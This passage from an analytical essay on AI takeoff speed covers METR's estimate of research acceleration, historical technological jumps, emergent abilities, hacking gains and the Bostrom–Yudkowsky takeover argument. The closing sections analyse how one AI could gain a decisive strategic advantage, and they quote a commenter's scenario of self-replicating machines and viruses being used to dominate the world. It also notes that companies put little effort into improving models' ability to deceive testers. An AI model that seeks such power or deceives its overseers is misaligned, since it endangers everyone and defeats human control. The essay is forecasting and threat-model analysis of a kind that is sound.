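Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, they have to improve three times as fast for that growth to double. If they used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gets about 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

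Cotra then uses a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, and assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms. Under this assumption, research output rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Growth in staff and compute used to offset this, but at the doubled pace it no longer does, so help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, around ten times as much labour is now needed as before, but calls this very uncertain.

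The tenfold figure refers to speed, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed for everyone else. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people.

This inference magnifies any error in its starting point. The table repeats the first two steps for other values of the overall pace, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth.

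| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The range that METR finds plausible, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to an almost tenfold range in labour. Using the figure for all developers, 1.4, AI would have to be giving Anthropic about three times the labour, which is impressive but much less strange than everyone there working ten times as fast.

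The square-root assumption matters just as much. If labour and experimental compute are complements, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, doubling the pace of progress would take much more than four times the labour, and perhaps no amount would be enough. An AI-driven doubling would then be very hard to explain. So if METR is right that AI caused the doubling, compute must be a weaker bottleneck than those estimates imply, at least for now.

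Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the gain from the company's internal models at about twelve times. But METR itself has warned against this kind of evidence. In a May post about a survey on AI use, METR (2026) said the most severe problem was that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic was using that survey to argue that its AI was not yet automating research, but the same weakness applies when staff report large gains.

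Code output gives a different estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a July note, Kwa (2026) argued that even though coding is only part of a researcher's job, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than double each researcher's overall productivity. The argument assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, the argument gives only a lower bound, so the gain could be threefold or tenfold.

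### The tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at research work. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI released a second report with the same main title on 18 November.

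According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

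These are large gains for seven months, but they don't imply a tenfold increase in labour. Suppose a researcher's whole job consists of two-to-four-hour tasks. If agents took over 46 per cent of the work without needing supervision, and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish 1.85 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over 90 per cent of the work.

This calculation leaves out some benefits. Agents can speed up work they cannot finish alone, and they can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But the calculation also leaves out the time people spend finding out which tasks failed. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. It says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In its November report, OpenAI still described people as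 central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to use judgement in choosing goals. The company has also published a graph of how much of its research work falls at each level of automation. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of this graph by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is as easy to automate as the work agents have already taken over. The difference between a success rate of 25 per cent in one area and 79 per cent in another is a reason to doubt that assumption.

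### What one point on the index is worth

To say that progress has doubled is to assume that a point high on the index represents the same amount of progress as a point lower down. Epoch AI used a closely related method to build an index of mathematical ability, and its formula shows what a point means there:

probability of a correct answer = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability. Each equal increase in θ multiplies the odds of a correct answer to a given question by the same factor. If a ten-point increase triples the odds, four such increases raise a model's chance of success from 10 per cent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 per cent.

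Points on this kind of scale are therefore equal in odds, but they may not be equal in anything people care about. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree is the same amount hotter. If the best scores in three successive years are 100, 110 and 130, the pace appears to have doubled. But if each point above 110 stands for half as much real ability as a point below it, progress was steady, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which is true. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change that gives Epoch's index better estimates of uncertainty, but no statistical refinement can determine how much real ability a point represents.

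Lewis's objection seriously weakens any claim that AI is twice as capable as before. It weakens the claim that the pace has changed less, because several scales can be compared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures in April, fitting eight kinds of curve to each and testing how well they predicted later data. Progress had accelerated on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by the hours a person needs to do them. It had not accelerated on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, although the earlier WeirdML data covered only about a year.

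The best explanation for that acceleration was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. So the index had already sped up once by about as much as METR now reports, and Epoch AI connected that change with new ways of training and running models, without appealing to automated researchers.

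This earlier change also complicates METR's comparison, because the baseline period starts in March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Any slower months from the old trend lower the baseline and make the past year look faster. The public index does suggest a more recent change, however. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November, set a record of 174 and scored above the trend for reasoning models. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, and METR's figure of 1.9 depends on internal models that outsiders cannot test.

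### Research without an answer key

METR's headline result applies to well-specified tasks, and the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study are concentrated in mathematics and programming. This fits Reed's point that AI gets good at what it can practise, since a computer can check the answers in those fields. A computer can't check the choice of which research question to pursue, or can do so only months later.

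METR tested the difference in a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR's original plot showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

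The models did much worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is its own staff's job, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Two kinds of task are a small sample, and METR's employees may judge work in their own speciality strictly. But designing an evaluation is a real part of AI research, and it requires deciding what would be worth knowing. If AI speeds up experiments but people still have to choose them, the pace of progress could double and then stop increasing, because researchers would have no time left to decide what their agents should do next.

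However, a company may not need much judgement to keep raising its scores. If many promising ideas are already waiting to be tested, faster testing alone can keep progress going for a good while, as long as there are enough chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

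### Will it compound?

In its first year, an intelligence explosion might look just like a one-off gain from a very good new tool. Cotra's last step shows how the two would later differ. If AI kept providing ten times the labour but never more, progress would gradually slow back down. Whether AI's help grows fast enough to prevent this slowdown depends, again, on how λ compares with β, and we can't determine whether it will from one measurement of the pace of progress.

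If the acceleration does compound, progress could be very fast. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

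Their forecast doesn't depend entirely on compounding. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, leads to the same milestone by the end of 2027. When they restrict their full model, which includes the feedback from automation, to runs that match the 1.7, the median date is February 2027. That date moves later if AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, because the speed-up has then grown more slowly than it usually does in the model.

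Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026 was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of that model. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. When an uncertain measurement is this far from informed forecasts, forecasters should usually revise their estimates only part of the way towards it. The lower end of METR's range, 1.3, would hardly have surprised Greenblatt. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the forecasters were wrong, since the AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and an Anthropic document six weeks earlier had already put the figure at 1.5 or more.

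Even a real doubling would not show that software can drive the process by itself, because computing power was also growing very fast in 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. METR's confidence about compute is about whether its growth sped up, but even steady growth gave researchers more chips for experiments every month. Nobody has measured how much of any doubling would have happened without the extra chips.

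## Do capabilities jump?

METR's finding at Anthropic was about the pace of progress, which can increase without a jump. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often jumps happen.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts (2015) began collecting cases of sudden technological progress and added to them until 2021. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the results for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the rating of the best chess program. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of ordinary progress the record represented. They called a jump large if it equalled more than a hundred years of progress and moderate if it equalled between ten and a hundred. They called it "robust" if they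 judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, illustrate the calculation. For decades, the highest known temperature for superconductivity had risen by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record from around 30 kelvin to over 90. At the old rate, that 60-degree rise would have taken about 146 years, though the study's own figure is 140.

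Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced moderate ones. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet they were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power, so there may have been no jump in power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

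On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which gives a single trend about a 2 per cent chance of one in the next twenty years. That is probably too high, because the researchers mostly picked trends where somebody suspected a jump. But a hundred separate trends would together produce about one such jump per decade. A jump in at least one AI ability is therefore much more likely than a jump in one particular ability, let alone in all of them together.

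Measuring jumps in years also suits AI badly, because AI improves so quickly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a review from Google DeepMind, cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and that the efficiency of language-model algorithms has doubled every eight months. Together these amount to an elevenfold increase every year, or more than thirty billionfold over ten years. An AI system could be alarmingly far ahead of its trend and still miss the study's ten-year minimum. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current era of AI in 2012, was only a few years ahead and didn't qualify.

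Some of the ten jumps came from smooth progress. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump of 351 years. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already fly at 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Speed and range both improved gradually over the next sixteen years, but the extra speed could not affect the Atlantic record until aeroplanes could fly about 1,600 miles.

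Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer example of a threshold effect. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first to do so was therefore bound to break the record for crossing speed by a wide margin. Grace notes that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on the curve used to project past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of warships, used as a stand-in, had been accelerating along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It was also a commercial failure, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty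 years. If AI research became a self-accelerating loop, forecasters extending an exponential would see jumps where others, using a better curve, saw the progress they expected.

Jumps also tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had such a change, and in fourteen of them one coincided with a jump. Superconducting temperatures, for example, rose about fourteen times as fast after the 1987 discovery as before it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

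### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a jump comes from biology. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has about four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, but the second, which was proportionally no larger, led to language, mathematics and spaceships. By analogy, AI companies could scale up their models a hundredfold several times with modest results, then do it once more and get something that outclasses everyone.

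The human step was also quick by evolutionary standards, taking about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. The essay itself calls this comparison forced, and nothing suggests that AI research and evolution progress at proportional rates.

In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano replies that evolution "really is optimizing something quite different" from human domination of the world. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems and will take easy improvements as soon as they find them. The essay compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten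 to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump from almost nothing to millions once it set one up, but only because it had made a mistake that few real companies would make.

The history of technology gives this reply some support. AI Impacts separated trends in a product's overall performance from trends in features, such as a ship's size, that are useful but not the product's main purpose. The sixteen features averaged two large jumps each, while the six measures of overall performance had none. Six trends is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if jumps happen mainly where nobody has been trying hard to make progress.

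Yudkowsky answers that generality was what mattered in human evolution. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit rivals, and the same kind of brain later turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant. He accepts that generality may develop along a different curve when engineers aim for it, but sees no reason to be confident that a slightly less general system with a small fraction of the impact must come first.

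The analogy between the human step and AI is stronger if that step came mostly from individual intelligence. *New report*, an outline of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists as an open problem how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain in the transition to humans. An obvious candidate for the one-time gain is the ability to pass on knowledge. Language models have been trained on much of what people have written, so AI has already had a large part of that gain.

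Human evolution is a single case, and nobody can measure the ability that changed. It shows that a modest physical difference can have enormous consequences, but it is very weak evidence about how likely that is for AI. Christiano's reply also applies only to abilities that companies are trying to improve. They have less reason to improve abilities such as deceiving a tester, so untapped easy gains could build up there, as they did in chimpanzees.

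### Emergent abilities

In 2022, language models seemed to offer more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large models have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models' scores. On some tests, models of very different sizes did about as well as random guessing, while a larger one did far better.

The following year, Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. According to Shah and colleagues, most of the possible jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, were on tests that used multiple-choice questions or required an exact match, so an almost correct answer earned nothing. When the researchers gave credit for getting closer, performance rose much more smoothly.

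Suppose a calculation has twenty steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes correctly in 36 per cent of attempts. If its accuracy per step rises to 99 per cent, it finishes correctly in 82 per cent.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
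| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A researcher who used only the hundred-step task would see almost no improvement while accuracy per step rose from 80 to 95 per cent, and then nearly all of the improvement over the next five points. Gaps in the data can also make gradual improvement look sudden. When five models span many orders of magnitude in size, a gradual rise between two of them looks like a jump. Ruan and colleagues later showed that they could accurately predict abilities from the 2022 paper.

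Calling emergence a mirage, as some summaries of these findings do, is right about the models but misleading about the consequences, because many real tasks are all or nothing. A single false step invalidates a proof, and a thief who must open ten locks gets nothing for opening nine. Shah and colleagues concede that people often ultimately care about the all-or-nothing result. They add that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after an ability has appeared, too late for it to serve as a warning.

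### One ability or all of them

The DeepMind review addresses jumps because the company's safety plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. Jumps are tolerable if they are moderate, rare and confined to a narrow ability, because the company can then test its precautions on each generation of models before the next one arrives.

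There is fairly good evidence that large jumps are rare. One study that the review cites predicted scores on broad collections of tests to within 20 percentage points when compute rose tenfold. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Single tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps were no more than 50 points. The reviewers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring over 90 per cent. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. Both gains came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

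Averaging explains part of this. If a general score averages fifty tests and one of them rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the general score rises by only 1.6 points. Shah and colleagues also argue that heavy investment makes progress smoother, because research divides into many separate problems. When a product needs all the solutions, a breakthrough on one problem leaves the others as bottlenecks. When the solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, so lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out.

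But an error of up to 20 points is large for a safety plan, since a forecast of 50 per cent could mean an actual result anywhere from 30 to 70. The review also treated a sudden gain from a new training method as unlikely, although it did not rule one out. Reasoning models are close to a counterexample. Their general scores made a one-off jump and then rose faster than before, a combination Grace noticed in older technologies. The jump was tiny compared with that of nuclear weapons, but it affected more than one task.

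A model can also surprise its developer after release. If a user discovers a better way to prompt it or connect it to tools, many people can gain an ability that the developer never tested.

Approximate continuity also doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow. If automated researchers multiply research effort, capabilities can rise sharply within months while following exactly the same curve relating capability to effort. Christiano, who has long argued that progress would be gradual, now thinks very fast progress is a serious possibility. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

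### From four-digit sums to Navier–Stokes

AI's recent progress has been most dramatic in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, traces it from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to the solution of a Millennium Prize problem. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 it was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. Then OpenAI's system solved the Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Hundreds of other important results came out around the same time.

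A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). Such results had recently seemed remote. An earlier Epoch AI interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, included the question of whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem.

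Nobody knows whether the step from the Olympiad to an Erdős problem is bigger than the step from an Erdős problem to Navier–Stokes. But each stage was recognisably harder than the one before, which fits fast continuous growth, while a sudden jump would have skipped the stages in between.

Two threshold effects could explain why the last stage felt so abrupt. The first is that a small gain in reliability can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task takes 88 hours and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system with a 95 per cent chance of getting each hour right would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance, it would succeed about 41 per cent of the time.

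The second is that mathematicians, and increasingly computers, can check a finished proof. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a company makes a hundred independent attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one correct proof, which it can identify by checking them all. A system that rarely succeeds in a single attempt can therefore solve a famous problem if someone pays for enough attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a good system repairs some of its mistakes as it goes, so the actual chance will differ.

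None of this rules out a real jump in research ability during 2026. Famous open problems are a poor way to detect one, because the score on each problem stays at zero for years and then goes straight to one. People who watched only those problems had almost no warning, while those who watched school competitions had about two years, if they were willing to believe that the trend would continue.

### Mythos and the seven months

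AI progress in hacking is less well known than progress in mathematics, but it has been measured better. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

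Most of those tests measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Progress at finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder, and a sudden rise in discoveries can come largely from such spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it.

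For exploitation, the evidence of a real step is good, since even the low end of the interval is three months ahead. The seven-month lead is small by the standards of older technologies, where a moderate jump is at least ten years, about 17 times as long. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. A seven-month lead means capabilities 1.8 times as high at the older pace and 3.4 times as high at the newer one.

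The practical change was larger than those factors suggest, because an attack works only if every step does. Mythos Preview could often build an exploit that let it run any code on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do. It completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three out of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every time. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin makes the general point that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

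Several models from two companies are above the old trend, which suggests that the trend itself became steeper rather than that a single model jumped. IAPS describes Claude Opus 4.6, from February, as a notable jump in its own right, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* places GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, far above the old trend as well. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly called Mythos Preview a step up at a time when performance was already improving rapidly.

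So hacking ability jumped modestly on top of an accelerating trend, and smooth improvement also crossed a threshold at which whole attacks began to work. These jumps were confined to one field, as DeepMind's plan requires, but they were not rare, which is a problem for the plan.

### Will AI research go the same way?

Patel thinks AI became good at mathematics quickly because people and computers can check the answers. AI research also has results that computers can check, so Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

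Part of the argument is that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and the answer to a random conjecture is of little use to them unless it leads to new ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies don't need it either, because they want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why.

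Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because one of its main ideas, attention, was already in use before the 2017 paper. A tireless system that combined and tested known ideas might have invented it sooner. The right combination is easy to pick out in hindsight, but in 2015 it was one of a great many that a machine would have had to test.

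The analogy is weakest when it comes to testing. Checking a formal proof takes little computation, and a proof that passes is almost certainly correct. An experiment in AI research uses scarce chips and can give the wrong answer. Suppose one idea in a hundred improves training, and one useless idea in twenty passes a small experiment by mistake. Out of a thousand ideas, the ten good ones and about fifty useless ones would pass, so five out of six apparent discoveries would be false. A second round of tests on those sixty would leave the ten good ideas and two or three useless ones.

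Repeating a test therefore solves much of the problem, though it requires more testing, as long as the second test doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. That could happen if the idea worked only in small models, or if the measure was a poor guide to what the company wanted. Cindy Wu, a critic whose objection Patel answers, says that defining measures AI cannot game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel proposes measures besides how well a model predicts unseen text, such as how many open mathematical problems a system can solve, and whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be hard to game, but they are slow and expensive to run, so a company couldn't use them to choose between thousands of small changes.

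Another commenter, who uses AI at work every day, doesn't see the progress that Patel describes. Patel largely agrees about the present, saying that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit videos. The forecast is that narrow skill at AI research will produce more general systems. Reasoning models are a precedent. Researchers first developed them on school mathematics and simple programming, and they then became useful in many other fields.

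In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026), who writes about language-model research, accepts the first half of that forecast and rejects the second. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on large numbers of chips. This would make experiments far easier to run, but Lambert doubts it would make the models dramatically different in nature, and expects good ideas to become more valuable as they become easier to carry out.

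The success in mathematics shows that a search through known ideas can go much further than most people expected, which should raise anyone's estimate of what automated AI research can do. How much to raise it depends mainly on whether small, cheap experiments are reliable, and mathematics provides no evidence about that. Well-informed people still disagree about the odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent, and they agreed that the difference was not huge.

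## The takeover argument that relies on speed

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave odds of an intelligence explosion, which is not in itself a disaster. The best-known argument linking such an explosion to disaster comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In their argument, an AI becomes superintelligent, outpaces everyone who might have stopped it and takes over the world for purposes nobody would have chosen. Its five premises rely on speed to very different degrees.

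1. AI reaches superintelligence. This is a claim about a level of ability, so it needs neither a discontinuity nor fast growth.
2. The AI's goals differ from ours. This needs neither. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a capable system can pursue almost any goal and that nobody knows how to give it the right one. Both could be true in a slow takeoff.
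3. One system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, before rivals or governments can respond. This needs fast growth, though a discontinuity would make it easier.
4. People cannot correct their errors afterwards, so alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, must succeed at the first attempt. In its strongest form this needs a discontinuity, or something that does the same job, because otherwise people could practise on systems that are almost as capable.
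5. What the AI does with its power is catastrophic for people. This needs neither. An AI that wants resources for its own ends has a reason to take ours, however long it took to become able to.

According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay, Bostrom expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage over all others mainly because takeoff might last only days or hours, leaving existing institutions no time to intervene. If the same AI developed over thirty years, its goals could still be wrong and its rule could still be catastrophic. But it would be much harder to believe that one system would leave all the others behind, or that people would get no useful practice with AI first.

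### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one AI company is six months ahead of another, and research becomes six times as fast once a company's systems reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first. By the time the follower reaches it six months later, the lead has grown from six months of progress to three years, measured at today's pace.

If both companies instead speed up on the same day, perhaps because both can buy the same research agents, the leader is still only six months ahead at the old pace, and the follower can now make that much progress in one month.

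| What happens | Size of the lead, in progress at today's pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both speed up sixfold on the same day | 6 months | 1 month |
| Each speeds up sixfold on reaching the same level | 3 years | 6 months |
| Each speeds up tenfold on reaching the same level | 5 years | 6 months |

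GovAI calculates that AI progress could reach the tenfold pace about a year and a half after AI research is fully automated, assuming that its central estimates hold and no other bottleneck appears.

Faster progress therefore widens a lead only if the leader gets the speed-up first and keeps it private. If a rival obtains the leader's work a month after completion, a leader moving at six times today's pace is ahead by only what would now take six months. A spy who steals the file containing a trained model gets all of its abilities at once, while legal copying is slower. GovAI cites an estimate that the best openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. At six times today's pace, a four-month delay would equal two years of progress at the current rate.

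The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this question in 2008, expects something close to the table's second row. He thinks progress comes from many small improvements spread across organisations that copy and trade with one another, so a single project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. The best reply is that a company whose own AIs do most of its research might share very little of it. GovAI points out that companies use such systems internally first, and that much automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. So far the leading companies have stayed fairly close. In hacking, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, measured against the old trend.

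### When does a lead become power?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project could gain such an advantage even without a very fast takeoff. He supposed that a thirty-year technological lead would have been decisive in the industrial age, so three years should be enough at ten times the pace. He later corrected the argument because it overlooked how a lead shrinks in calendar time when everyone speeds up together, as in the table's second row. Even without that problem, the sixfold case falls far short, because a six-month lead is worth thirty years of progress only at sixty times today's pace.

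Thirty years is a guess, and history doesn't provide a reliable figure. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century, with much help from disease and local allies. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme jump in AI Impacts' study, and for four years after 1945 only the United States had them. Yet it did not come to rule the world, partly because it didn't try. World domination can also be harder than destruction because, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, it may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

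Physical limits make a lead in AI less valuable outside software. Suppose AI research goes six times as fast, but weapons development goes only one and a half times as fast because it requires building prototypes and testing them on ranges. A six-month lead would then produce only nine months' worth of normal progress in weapons. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that an AI would need power stations, raw materials and factories, and that any better machines for building these would have to be built first. Rivals could also notice construction on that scale.

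In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replies that self-replicating machines could get around the problem. In this scenario, the AI orders a small amount of protein by post and uses it to build machines that copy themselves every hundred seconds. Within about two hours, they have made a million nuclear missiles from uranium in seawater. Two hours allow 72 doublings, so the limit would be the supply of uranium rather than the number of machines. At the concentrations another commenter gives, a million bombs would need the uranium from about half the water in the Mediterranean. That commenter's own estimate is more than the whole sea, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The first commenter then suggests that the AI could threaten the world with viruses instead, which need very little raw material.

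So a lead of a few months seems most likely to become decisive where there is little to build, as in hacking, or where a weapon spreads by itself. Across the rest of a modern military, a lead that short would be decisive only if growth were much faster than in the table's sixfold or tenfold cases.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think speed doesn't matter

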